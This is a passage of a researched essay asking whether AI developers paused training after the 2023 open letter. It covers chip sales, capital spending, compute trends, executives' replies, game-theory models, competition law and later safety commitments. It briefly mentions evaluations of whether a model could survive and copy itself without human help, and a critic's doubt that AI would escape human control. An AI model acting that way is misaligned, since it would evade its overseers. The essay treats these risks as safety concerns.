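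An earlier Omdia estimate shows how rough such counts can be. Omdia reported that Nvidia had shipped 900 tons of H100s in the second quarter, and it calculated a total of 300,000 units by assuming that each weighed about 3 kilograms, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Reportedly Shipping 900 Tons of H100 AI GPUs This Quarter*. At 4 kilograms each, the total would be 225,000.

Nvidia's annual report gives a partial check on Omdia's estimate that Microsoft and Meta bought equal shares. *estimates of gpu or equivalent resources of large ai players* quotes Nvidia's disclosure that one indirect customer, meaning one that buys mostly through intermediaries, accounted for about 19 per cent of revenue, or $11.6 billion, in the financial year to January 2024. That customer was most likely Microsoft. Nvidia has to disclose any customer that accounts for more than 10 per cent of revenue, and it disclosed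 no other indirect customer for the full year. So either Meta bought at most about half as much as Microsoft, or Nvidia mismeasured its indirect sales. Omdia's estimate might still be right for a single quarter, but probably not for the year.

Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, which is probably why they buy fewer from Nvidia, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia sells half a million AI chips and bags $14.5 billion*. Google trained Gemini on its own TPUs, which Nvidia's sales figures don't include, so its small share of Nvidia's sales doesn't suggest that it held back.

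Meta was planning to buy far more. In January 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that by the end of the year it would have about 350,000 H100s, and computing power equal to about 600,000 H100s with its other chips included. He announced this after the six months were over, so it doesn't show what Meta had decided during them. Meta's earlier purchases began for a reason unrelated to GPT-4. It was short of chips for recommending Reels, its short videos, and Zuckerberg decided to build enough capacity for Reels and another AI service of the same size. Air Street Press quotes him recalling that the decision was "somewhat controversial" and drew questions about spending. Air Street Press judged Meta likely to be one of the largest operators of GPU clusters in the world.

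### Capital spending was flat in the spring

The four largest American buyers also report capital spending, their outlay on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. Here the evidence is less one-sided. In billions of dollars, their quarterly results for 2023 were:

| Company | January–March | April–June | July–September | October–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 7.8 | 10.7 | 11.2 | 11.5 |
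| Alphabet | 6.3 | 6.9 | 8.1 | 11.0 |
| Amazon | 14.2 | 11.5 | 12.5 | 14.6 |
| Meta | 7.1 | 6.4 | 6.8 | 7.9 |
| Total | 35.4 | 35.5 | 38.6 | 45.0 |

The companies define capital expenditure differently. Microsoft includes assets acquired under finance leases, for example, and Amazon's figure covers warehouses as well as data centres. The total is therefore only a rough guide, but it barely changed between the first and second quarters of 2023, when a reaction to the letter might have appeared. Amazon and Meta spent less in the second quarter than in the first. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent less in each of those quarters than the $7.6 billion it spent in the last quarter of 2022.

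Meta also cut its 2023 spending forecast twice. In February, before the letter, it lowered the forecast from $34–37 billion to $30–33 billion as it switched to a new data-centre design. In July, during the six-month pause the letter had called for, it lowered the forecast again, to $27–30 billion. The timing of the July cut is consistent with an effect of the letter, but Meta gave other reasons. It said it had saved money, particularly on non-AI servers, and that delays to projects and equipment deliveries had pushed some spending into 2024. It also said it had not reduced its overall investment plans. Meta finished the year at $28.1 billion and forecast higher spending for 2024.

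Alphabet gave similar reasons for its modest spending in the second quarter. It was fitting out offices more slowly because it expected to hire fewer people, and some data-centre construction was late. Servers were its largest expense, and spending on them included a meaningful increase for AI computing. Amazon was cutting spending on warehouses and transport after expanding too fast during the pandemic, but it was spending more on its cloud business, partly for generative AI.

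Late buildings and deliveries may well have slowed some developers' training, which would count as a slowdown in the sense used here, but not as an effect of the letter. These explanations come from the companies, which had reason to reassure investors that they were keeping up in AI. But a company that had decided to train less would have had no reason to cut spending on offices and warehouses while protecting spending on AI servers. Nvidia's figures also support the explanations. Its data-centre revenue more than doubled while its largest customers' total spending stayed flat, so those customers were spending a larger share of their budgets on AI.

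Microsoft's spending is the most relevant to the letter because Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power. On 25 April, a month after the letter, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told investors to expect a material increase in spending in the next quarter because of investment in AI infrastructure. Spending then rose by 37 per cent.

### Did training compute fall behind its trend?

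Developers can buy more chips without using them to train larger models, so training compute has to be checked separately. Epoch AI found that, among models released up to May 2024, the training compute of notable and frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year. For the ten largest language models at any time, growth since mid-2020 was about fivefold a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 3.1 to 7.3. A separate Epoch AI analysis breaks down the growth since 2018. In a typical year, developers used about 1.7 times as many chips as the year before, ran them for 1.5 times as long, and used chips that were 1.4 times as fast.

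Tracking the largest known model over time can show whether 2023 fell short. The list below omits models that only slightly exceeded the previous record.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Training compute (FLOP) | Months since previous | Multiple of previous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | | |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | About 10²⁴ | 16 | 3 |
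| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 6 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 11 | 8 |
| Gemini Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 9 | 2.4 |
| Grok-3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 14 | 9 |

The timing of new models, taken alone, shows no sign of a pause. Gemini Ultra came nine months after GPT-4, and two of the three previous intervals between models were longer. Its release to customers in February 2024 came 11 months after GPT-4, the same interval as between PaLM and GPT-4.

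Training compute grew 2.4-fold in the nine months between GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, or about 3.3-fold a year, which was slower than the trend. But GPT-4 had been an unusually large jump, so a smaller increase after it doesn't necessarily mean that developers were slowing down. Epoch AI tested this by extrapolating from GPT-3. If compute had grown fourfold a year, the largest model would have taken about 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023 and 4 × 10²⁵ in December. Fivefold growth would have given 3 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵. Both GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra fall between the two projections.

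GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023, is another reason for caution about whether OpenAI complied. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nominally 5 per cent more than GPT-4's, but the estimates are too rough for that gap to be meaningful. OpenAI gave the model's knowledge cutoff as April 2023, so if it came from a new pretraining run and not from further work on GPT-4, much of that run probably fell within the six months. The run would have been too close to the letter's threshold to tell whether it exceeded it.

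The longest gap since 2021 between clear records in training compute was the 14 months after Gemini Ultra. It matters more than the shorter gap in 2023, because companies would have planned many of their 2024 models during the six months when the letter asked them to pause. If the letter had persuaded developers to plan smaller runs, the effect might have appeared then. But in 2024 these companies were buying chips at a record rate, and OpenAI, at least, was preparing a run ten times the size of GPT-4 and waiting for the cluster to do it, which is hard to reconcile with a decision to stay near GPT-4 scale. Grok-3 then raised the record enough that growth since GPT-4 averaged about fivefold a year, at the upper end of the earlier trend.

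### Why a short delay would not show

This evidence does not rule out a delay of a few months. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a complete six-month halt would reduce the largest model's compute by a factor of about 2.1. When Epoch AI infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores, as it did in part for Gemini Ultra, its estimates are off by almost exactly that factor on average. A three-month delay would reduce compute by a factor of only about 1.5, well within the uncertainty of the estimate for GPT-4.

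Even with more models, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a six-month pause in growth. Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024 grew 4.4-fold a year, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.5 to 11.8. If compute had normally grown 4.5-fold a year but stood still for six of those 27 months, average growth would have been about 3.2-fold a year, which is well inside the interval.

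Even if every company had paused, training compute might have fallen below its trend only briefly, because companies could have kept buying chips during the pause and caught up with a larger run in October. The lack of a visible drop is therefore weak evidence about whether companies complied, though it is better evidence against a lasting slowdown.

The data are clearer over longer periods. Of the models Epoch AI later listed as trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, only GPT-4 was out when the letter appeared. GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra followed by the end of 2023. The latest published count, from about mid-2025, has 33 models. Epoch AI could not confidently exclude another 22, though it thought they were probably below the threshold. The number is almost certainly higher now. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 models above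 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times that threshold, by the start of 2027.

As of November 2026, Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Its research summary gives a 90 per cent interval of four- to sixfold a year and lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 24 times GPT-4's compute. Larger runs may exist, because developers now disclose too little for outsiders to estimate the training compute of many of their newest models.

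## Why did no company stop?

No developer is known to have cancelled or postponed a training run because of the letter. Executives at Google, OpenAI and Microsoft explained publicly why they would not pause or what they disliked about the proposal, and several prominent critics argued that nobody should pause. Some thought a halt would do harm, and others said only that they could not stop while their competitors carried on. If that was their real reason, a better-organised appeal might have persuaded them.

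### What the companies said

Sundar Pichai saw no effective way to pause "without getting governments involved". When a host of the podcast Hard Fork asked why he could not email Google's engineers and tell them to take a break, he replied, "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?", as Mollman reported on 31 March.

He was right that Google could not deliver the pause alone, since the signatories had asked all key actors to take part. But he didn't say what Google would do if the others stopped. Google was building Gemini to catch up with OpenAI, so a joint pause at GPT-4's level would have left OpenAI with the best model for another six months. It was also unclear whether a government could organise a pause. Two days earlier Arati Prabhakar, the White House's science adviser, had said of calls to pull the plug on AI, "I'm not sure there is a single plug," according to Axios'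 *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023).

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, later gave his reasons to Sebastian Mallaby for the book *The Infinity Machine*. In a passage that williamkiely posted on the forum LessWrong, Hassabis asks who would have stopped apart from the people who signed, and who would have monitored them. He also argues that a pause could have made matters worse, because chips would keep improving during a ten-year moratorium and a lone programmer might then have the computing power of a data centre at home.

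That argument is weak against a six-month pause. Training chips have become about 1.4 times as fast each year. At that rate, a chip would be about 29 times as fast after ten years but only 1.2 times as fast after six months. Hassabis also found some hope in having only a few leading developers, who all knew one another. Those are good conditions for negotiating a pause, though he mentioned them as something a long moratorium would destroy.

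Sam Altman agreed with "parts of the thrust" of the letter, according to Jackson in *Microsoft's chief scientific officer says there's no need for a pause*. But he complained that it lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause", SiliconANGLE reported in April. OpenAI could have supplied that detail most easily, because only it knew how much compute GPT-4 had taken. Altman is not known to have proposed a threshold or made OpenAI's earlier suggestion of a limit on growth more precise.

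Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, was less sympathetic. Its president, Brad Smith, said on 12 April that he did not see people pausing and would "rather see government move faster", Capelouto (2023) reported in *Microsoft president*. Smith objected that a pause would achieve nothing if regulation paused too. But the signatories wanted policymakers to work on new rules while the companies held off training. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, called the letter a "very ill-defined request" and told Fortune he would prefer research to accelerate, Jackson reported. A promise from Google to stop would not have answered either man's objection.

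Anthropic's reasons are less clear. Dario Amodei was open to slowing down together with other companies once models became dangerous, but he did not think they had yet. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had already delayed releasing its first Claude by roughly six months, on its own, because it was unsure of the model's safety. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, so OpenAI probably launched ChatGPT and won the public's attention during that delay. Delaying a release is different from halting a training run, but the episode shows that a company waiting alone could lose public attention to a competitor.

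### Critics who opposed any pause

Yann LeCun of Meta and Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, opposed a pause even if all the companies stopped together. In an online discussion with Ng, LeCun said the proposal smacked of "a new wave of obscurantism". He thought governments should regulate products that reach the public and leave research alone. He also thought it was too early to worry about controlling human-level AI when nobody had a design for it, just as nobody could design seat belts before there were cars.

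LeCun's distinction between research and products is not an argument against pausing the training runs that worried the signatories, because in the same discussion he described OpenAI's work on GPT-4 as product development and said that regulating products was not necessarily a bad thing. His stronger objection was that the danger was too remote to justify stopping anything. There is little reason to doubt that he meant it, since Meta was far below GPT-4 scale and had no training run that the pause would have stopped.

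Ng expected models better than GPT-4 to help people with education and health care, so he considered a six-month delay a real loss. Axios quoted him as writing that there was "no realistic way" to stop every team unless governments stepped in, and that having governments pause technologies they did not understand would be "awful innovation policy". He disagreed with the signatories largely about the size of the risk. He thought biologists had been right to contain risky genetic experiments in the 1970s because a pathogen could escape, but he considered it implausible that an AI system would escape human control in the coming decades.

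At a London festival in September, Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn and Inflection AI, called the pause "foolish" and "anti-humanist" (Prakash, 2023, *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman dismisses calls to halt AI development as ‘foolish’*). He argued that larger models could be more sophisticated and therefore safer, and that people would still be riding horses if they had refused to drive until someone invented crumple zones. According to City A.M.'s *Linkedin founder slams efforts to rein in AI as ‘anti-humanist’*, he also warned that bad actors would ignore a pause and leave good ones behind.

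Hoffman had money at stake, as a co-founder of Inflection and an early investor in OpenAI. He also exaggerated the request when he mocked the idea that "every human being is going to stop" because of a letter, since the signatories asked only a handful of companies to stop one kind of work. His point about bad actors is more serious, and others made it about particular countries. *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (Meyer, 2023) quoted the technology investor Daniel Petre, who saw "no way" that China or Russia would stop if the big American companies did.

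Petre may have been right about what those countries would do, but it would not have mattered much within six months. Every other known model had used less than half as much compute as GPT-4, so a Chinese developer would have had to more than double its compute to exceed GPT-4's by September, while facing the same wait for chips as everyone else. The objection is much stronger against a pause with no end date.

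### Two ways to describe the race

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps distinguish companies that were waiting for their rivals to pause from companies that would have kept training regardless. Suppose companies A and B each decide whether to pause or train. The numbers below rank each company's outcomes from 3 (best) to 0 (worst), with A's number first.

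The best-known model of a race is the prisoner's dilemma:

| | B pauses | B trains |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A trains | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by training and 2 by pausing. If B trains, A gets 1 by training and 0 by pausing. Training is better for A in both cases, and the same holds for B, so both train and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 2 each if both had paused. An appeal to pause cannot work in this game, even if everybody believes it will, because a company that expects its rival to pause still expects to get more by training.

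In an assurance game, a joint pause is each company's favourite outcome:

| | B pauses | B trains |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A trains | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A does best by matching B. If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 2 by training. If B trains, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by training. It is therefore stable for both to pause or for both to train, and which happens depends on what each company expects the other to do. If A thinks B will pause with probability p, it expects 3p from pausing and 2p + (1 − p) = p + 1 from training, so it should pause when p is above one half. An appeal could succeed if it made each company believe that the other was more likely to pause than to train.

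The two games are easy to confuse. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, from the 2026 debate about pausing, explains its title by saying that AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, but whoever slows alone risks defeat. That description fits both tables. The games differ only in what a company would do if it knew its rivals had stopped. The outcome in 2023 doesn't show which game the companies were in either, because in both games neither company gains by stopping alone.

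### Did anyone offer to stop if the others did?

In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute took the optimistic view that the laboratories "themselves would like a pause" but felt competitive pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. This describes an assurance game. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the institute, still spoke partly in those terms six months later, when he told The Guardian (2023) that many corporate leaders had privately wanted a pause but were trapped in a "race to the bottom", and that no company could pause alone.

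Tegmark did not name these leaders, and executives have reasons to sound agreeable when talking to a campaigner. They could also want a pause and still be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company prefers a joint pause to a race but would most like to race alone. A public offer to stop if the others did would be better evidence. A company in an assurance game would lose very little by making one, and the other companies would learn what they needed to know.

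No frontier developer is known to have proposed a coordinated pause in 2023. Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism in June 2026, and Axios described it as the first frontier laboratory to do so explicitly. In 2023, Emad Mostaque came closest by signing the letter and saying it was time to "put commercial priorities to the side", according to *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*. But his company, Stability AI, was too small to be training the kind of system the letter asked developers to pause.

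OpenAI's failure to propose a joint pause is the most telling. Altman could have turned the schedule he gave the Senate in May into an offer not to start training GPT-5 if Google stopped training Gemini. OpenAI would have kept its lead while giving up almost nothing if Google had accepted, and it would have lost nothing if Google had refused and had to explain why. OpenAI may have wanted to keep the option of large rehearsal runs, or it may have doubted that Google would keep a promise. Still, if OpenAI wanted a joint pause and lacked only confidence in its rivals, such an offer would have been an unusually low-risk way to test them.

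Google's position was different because it was trying to catch up. A company that is behind may prefer a race it expects to win over a joint pause, in which case neither table describes its preferences. The available evidence fits a prisoner's dilemma, or plain disagreement with the letter's aim, better than it fits the institute's assumption. But that evidence is limited to executives' public statements, and they had legal and commercial reasons to avoid making promises about their competitors' business.

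### More companies, and one that refuses

Even if every company wants a joint pause, agreement becomes harder as more of them have to join. Suppose a pause is worth 3 to each company only if all the others keep it, and 0 if even one of them trains. A company that trains gets 2 if all the others pause and 1 otherwise. It should then pause only if it thinks there is at least an even chance that every other company will. If the others decide independently and are equally reliable, the confidence it needs in each of them rises quickly:

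| Companies in the pause | Confidence needed in each of the others |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 71% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 10 | 93% |

With five companies, 80 per cent confidence in each rival isn't enough for a company to stop, because the chance that all four keep their word is only 41 per cent. This calculation assumes that the rivals decide independently, but real companies watch one another. The problem is easier than the table suggests if they all expect the others to follow a respected leader, and harder if they all expect one defection to lead to many more.

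A single company that rejects the aim of a pause can undo it. Suppose B agrees with LeCun that a pause is harmful, and so prefers a race to a joint pause. B then trains regardless of what A does. A would get a payoff of 0 for pausing alone and 1 for training, so it trains too, even if it wanted to stop. Convincing A that B is honest doesn't help, because B intends to keep training.

A rival's refusal to pause matters only if that rival can overtake the companies that do. A six-month limit at GPT-4 scale would not have restricted Hoffman's Inflection or LeCun's Meta. In the spring of 2023, a pause may have needed the agreement of as few as two companies, OpenAI and Google, with Anthropic a possible third. A pause lasting into 2024 would have needed Meta's agreement as well.

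### No inspector, no penalty, no host

The signatories could have changed what companies expected of one another only by persuading them that cheating would be noticed. But they proposed neither an inspector nor a precise threshold, so a company could have trained a model slightly larger than GPT-4 and argued that it had complied.

A pause would have been difficult to inspect even if the companies had agreed on a numerical limit on training. If Omdia's rough estimate of chip sales is right and the chips were all H100s, Microsoft or Meta could have done a six-month training run at GPT-4 scale on about 2 per cent of the chips it bought in a single quarter of 2023, while using the rest to serve customers. Counting chips or measuring a data centre's electricity use would probably not have revealed the run. An inspector would have needed records of what the chips were computing, which the companies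 treated as trade secrets.

Slow detection makes cheating more attractive. Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma can sometimes keep a pause going if they meet again and again and each threatens to resume training when another cheats. In the first table, a company that keeps its word gets 2 in each period. One that cheats gets 3 until the others notice, and 1 in every period after that. Let k be the number of periods before they notice, and let δ be the weight a company gives to the next period compared with the present one. Keeping the pause is worthwhile if

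2 ≥ 3(1 − δᵏ) + δᵏ, which simplifies to δᵏ ≥ ½

If rivals notice cheating after one period, a company will keep to a pause only if it values the next period at least half as much as the present. If they take three periods to notice, it must value the next period at least 79 per cent as much. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about six months before announcing it, so a company that cheated in the spring of 2023 could have kept it secret until the pause was over.

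A penalty would have changed the incentives more directly. In the prisoner's dilemma above, training is always worth 1 more than pausing, so a fine worth more than 1 would make pausing the better choice whatever the other company did. If cheating is caught only some of the time, the fine multiplied by the probability of detection has to exceed 1. The signatories could not impose fines, and a company that broke a voluntary pause would have risked only embarrassment. This is the strongest argument for Pichai's view that governments had to be involved.

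The signatories also didn't name anyone to bring the companies together. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, complained to Axios that the moratorium contained "no literal proposals" beyond taking time to work on the issue. Players in an assurance game need a chance to exchange promises, and an open letter to "all AI labs" did not provide one.

### Would a pause have been legal?

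A private agreement to stop training could also have broken competition law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union specifically lists agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment" among those it prohibits. An agreement among rivals not to train better models looks like a limit on technical development.

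Good intentions would not necessarily have made a joint pause legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected the defence, holding that competitors cannot justify such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The comparison is imperfect because the carmakers were withholding a safety benefit, whereas AI companies would have said they were providing one.

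European competition law exempts some agreements that promote technical or economic progress and share the benefits with consumers. But the restriction must be indispensable and must not let the parties eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. A voluntary pause needed all the leading developers to be effective, but the more of them joined, the harder it would have been to show that competition survived.

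A company would have taken some legal risk even by publicly offering to stop if the others did. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, for using a call with investors to invite its only rival to stop competing on price. An AI company's lawyers might have advised against a similar offer, so the lack of offers in 2023 is slightly weaker evidence that nobody wanted a joint pause.

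OpenAI and Google could have jointly asked Congress for a moratorium, which would have been legally safer than a private agreement to pause. American courts generally protect businesses that petition the government together, even for laws that would reduce competition. Competition law was therefore a reason to avoid a private deal, but it doesn't explain why the companies didn't lobby for a moratorium. Pichai, Altman, Smith and Horvitz did not mention competition law in their reported replies, so it was probably not the main obstacle to a pause.

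### What the signatories expected

Most early signatories seem to have had little hope of a pause. Two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Struckman and Kupiec, emailed 143 of them for a course project and received 37 contributions, including conversations with 21 people (*Why They're Worried*, 2023). Almost none of the contributors had signed with much hope that large developers would stop for six months. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, did not believe that "anybody that signed that letter" expected a pause.

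Some signatories did not agree with the request for a pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but valued a public statement in which technology leaders called AI too important to leave to the market. Perilli did not want OpenAI to stop its work. James Koppel, who worried about human extinction, thought nobody could safely build anything more powerful than GPT-4. Most of the contributors wanted the attention of regulators or the public. Joe Kwon, for example, said he would be happy if the letter drew attention to the risks, even if the moratorium failed.

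The sample is small, and Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge its bias. They also did most of the interviews in late April and early May, when no large developer had announced a pause, so people who had once been hopeful may have wrongly remembered expecting no pause. Hindsight may also have affected Tegmark, who told The Guardian in September that he had not expected the companies to stop and considered the letter a success because politicians had begun to take the risks seriously. But doubts were widespread from the beginning. On 30 March, Axios reported that few people in the technology industry expected a voluntary or compulsory slowdown any time soon.

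Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, told Struckman and Kupiec that the companies were not interested in destroying the world but were unlikely to pause, partly because they did not trust one another to do the same. This is close to an assurance game, in which each company would pause if it trusted the others to pause too. Perilli, another interviewee, thought trust would make no difference, because developers who saw a once-in-a-lifetime chance to build human-level AI would not let researchers or ethicists stop them.

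Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, hoped the letter would give companies "some cover" for being cautious. He believed they had slowed down, but admitted that nobody could know how fast they would otherwise have gone. Cover would have helped an executive who wanted to stop but feared looking weak to investors. The institute's plan, however, depended on companies trusting their rivals to pause too. Cover could not create that trust, because companies could see, as Axios did, that hardly anyone expected a pause.

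## What did the companies agree to instead?

Between May 2023 and May 2024, the companies that had declined to pause made a series of public promises about AI safety. The letter's defenders count these promises as a success for the letter. Whether that is fair depends on how much the promises restricted the companies, and on whether the companies would have made them anyway. Of the six steps below, only Anthropic's policy and the Seoul commitments limited training, and both let each company decide when the limit applied.

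| Step | Date | Who took part | Limit on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on AI Risk | 30 May 2023 | Hundreds of researchers and executives | None |
| White House commitments | 21 July 2023 | 7 companies, later 16 | None |
| Frontier Model Forum | July 2023 | 4 companies, 6 by the end of 2024 | None |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 September 2023 | Anthropic | Pause if safeguards fall behind capabilities |
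| UK summit | 1–2 November 2023 | Governments and companies | None |
| Seoul commitments | 21 May 2024 | 16 companies | No development if risks stay above the company's own thresholds |

### What each step required

The 22-word Statement on AI Risk calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but does not commit its signatories to any action. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all signed it, though none of them had signed the pause letter.

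The White House commitments went further. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to have their own staff and outside experts red-team major new models, to protect unreleased weights from theft, to label AI-generated images and sound, and to report publicly on what their models could and could not do. The letter's signatories had also asked for watermarking and outside scrutiny.

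The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) set a threshold similar to the letter's. Its commitments about particular models apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and it lists GPT-4 as an example of that frontier. But the White House wanted companies to test such a model when they released it, not to delay training it. A company that trained a far larger model and kept it in-house would mainly have had to protect the weights.

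Eight more companies joined in September, including Cohere, Nvidia and Stability AI. For them, the White House changed the commitments to cover models more capable than each company's own best model, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The July wording would not have covered a small developer's models until one of them overtook GPT-4.

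The companies had also promised the White House that they would set up or join a body for sharing safety standards. In July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes technical reports on safety practices. The forum gave the leading developers a regular place to talk, which they had lacked when the letter came out, but it did not limit training.

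Anthropic's promise came closest to the letter's request. On 19 September, three days before the six months ended, Anthropic (2023) published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause "scaling" whenever its models' abilities outpaced its safety procedures. Scaling meant making models more capable by any method, including better algorithms as well as more compute.

Anthropic sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on those that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. It put Claude 2 at level 2, for models with early signs of dangerous knowledge but no significant risk of catastrophe, and thought its competitors' best models probably belonged there too. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing whether it could survive and copy itself without human help. Before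 training such a model, Anthropic had to protect the weights well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal them and foreign states could do so only at significant expense. If tests showed that a model was approaching level 3 before those protections were ready, Anthropic would stop training.

The letter called for a pause whether or not any model had been proven dangerous, but Anthropic would stop only if its own tests found a danger that its safeguards could not handle. Anthropic judged that no existing model met that condition, so the policy did not prevent it from training Claude 3.

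The British government was promoting similar policies before its summit at Bletchley Park in November. Anthropic welcomed this in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, repeated its promise to pause and said it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies. The governments at the summit, including those of the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI but did not restrict training.

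Six months later, at a second summit in Seoul, 16 companies adopted a version of Anthropic's idea. According to the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed that before the next summit, in France, it would publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk. Each also committed, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the letter, particularly welcomed the commitments to halt models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*.

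The Seoul commitments covered xAI and Mistral, which had been too new to take part in a pause in March 2023, and the UK government emphasised that companies from China and the United Arab Emirates had joined. But each company chose its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", so a company that set them high enough would never have to stop. In early 2026 Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, counted 11 companies besides Anthropic with similar frameworks, which leaves at least four of the 16 signatories without a published framework.

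### Did the letter cause any of this?

As the six months ran out, the Future of Life Institute credited the letter with starting "the global conversation about AI risk" in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023). It noted that the European Union had since strengthened its draft AI law, Congress had held hearings, the White House had called emergency meetings, and polls had shown widespread concern. In its newsletter, *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later*, the institute conceded that "a pause never materialized" and that the race between companies had, if anything, intensified. Axios credited the letter with making it more normal to voice deep fears about AI, but did not test that claim.

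The institute's list shows only that these things happened after the letter. They also happened after the launches of ChatGPT, which had made AI a common topic of conversation, and GPT-4, which came out about a week before the letter's date. In early May, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most respected researchers in the field, left Google and began warning publicly about AI's dangers. He had not signed the letter, but he did sign the statement on extinction. Commercial investment in generative AI was also surging when the White House announced its agreement, as PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted. The European Commission had proposed its AI law in 2021, so the letter can at most have influenced the later drafting.

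Polls could help separate these causes if pollsters had asked the public the same question shortly before and after the letter became news. The institute reported that 80 per cent of Americans did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves, and Rachel Bronson, one of the signatories, said that two-thirds of American adults wanted regulation of generative AI. These figures describe opinion in 2023, but without a before-and-after comparison they don't show what had changed it.

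Neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul commitments mention the letter. This is weak evidence that it had no influence, because governments seldom credit campaigners when they announce a deal with companies. In the introduction to its 2023 policy, Anthropic credited the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities, along with policy proposals in Britain, the European Union and the United States. It did not mention the letter there.

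The institute's newsletter also pointed to a speech on 13 September in which Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, referred to a possible risk of extinction from AI. The May statement was about extinction, so her speech is better evidence of that statement's influence than of the letter's. The clearest official trace of the letter is in the Senate hearing of 16 May, where Josh Hawley asked Altman whether he would pause for six months. His question shows that the idea had reached lawmakers within eight weeks, but not that it changed what they did.

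The May statement also gives reason to doubt that the letter alone made such fears respectable. Its organisers wrote that people still found it difficult to speak up about the most severe risks of AI, and that the statement was meant to make this easier. If they were right, much of that difficulty remained after the letter. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic probably did more than the letter to make the fears respectable when they signed a statement that used the word "extinction". The letter may have helped persuade them to sign, since a statement that asked for nothing must have looked moderate beside a demand to stop training, but this is a guess about their motives.

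The letter most likely added to alarm that was already growing, and it gave reporters and senators a concrete proposal to put to executives. Most of the signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec heard from had wanted attention from regulators or the public, and by that standard the letter did well. The case that it led to the companies' commitments is much weaker. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, told Axios that the White House commitments were "not nearly up to the task" and placed his hopes for slowing AI development in the British summit. Gary Marcus, another signatory, complained in the institute's anniversary statement that there had been a lot of talk but no new laws.

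### How well did companies keep their White House commitments?

Nobody had arranged to check whether the companies kept their commitments. PBS noted at the time that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the companies or hold them to account. Two years later, Wang and colleagues tried to check using the companies' own published material.

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had an insider threat detection programme. They searched for documents that each of the 16 companies had released by 31 December 2024. Two of them scored every indicator independently and agreed 76 per cent of the time, and the whole team settled the remaining cases by discussion. They attributed much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments, such as "advancing privacy".

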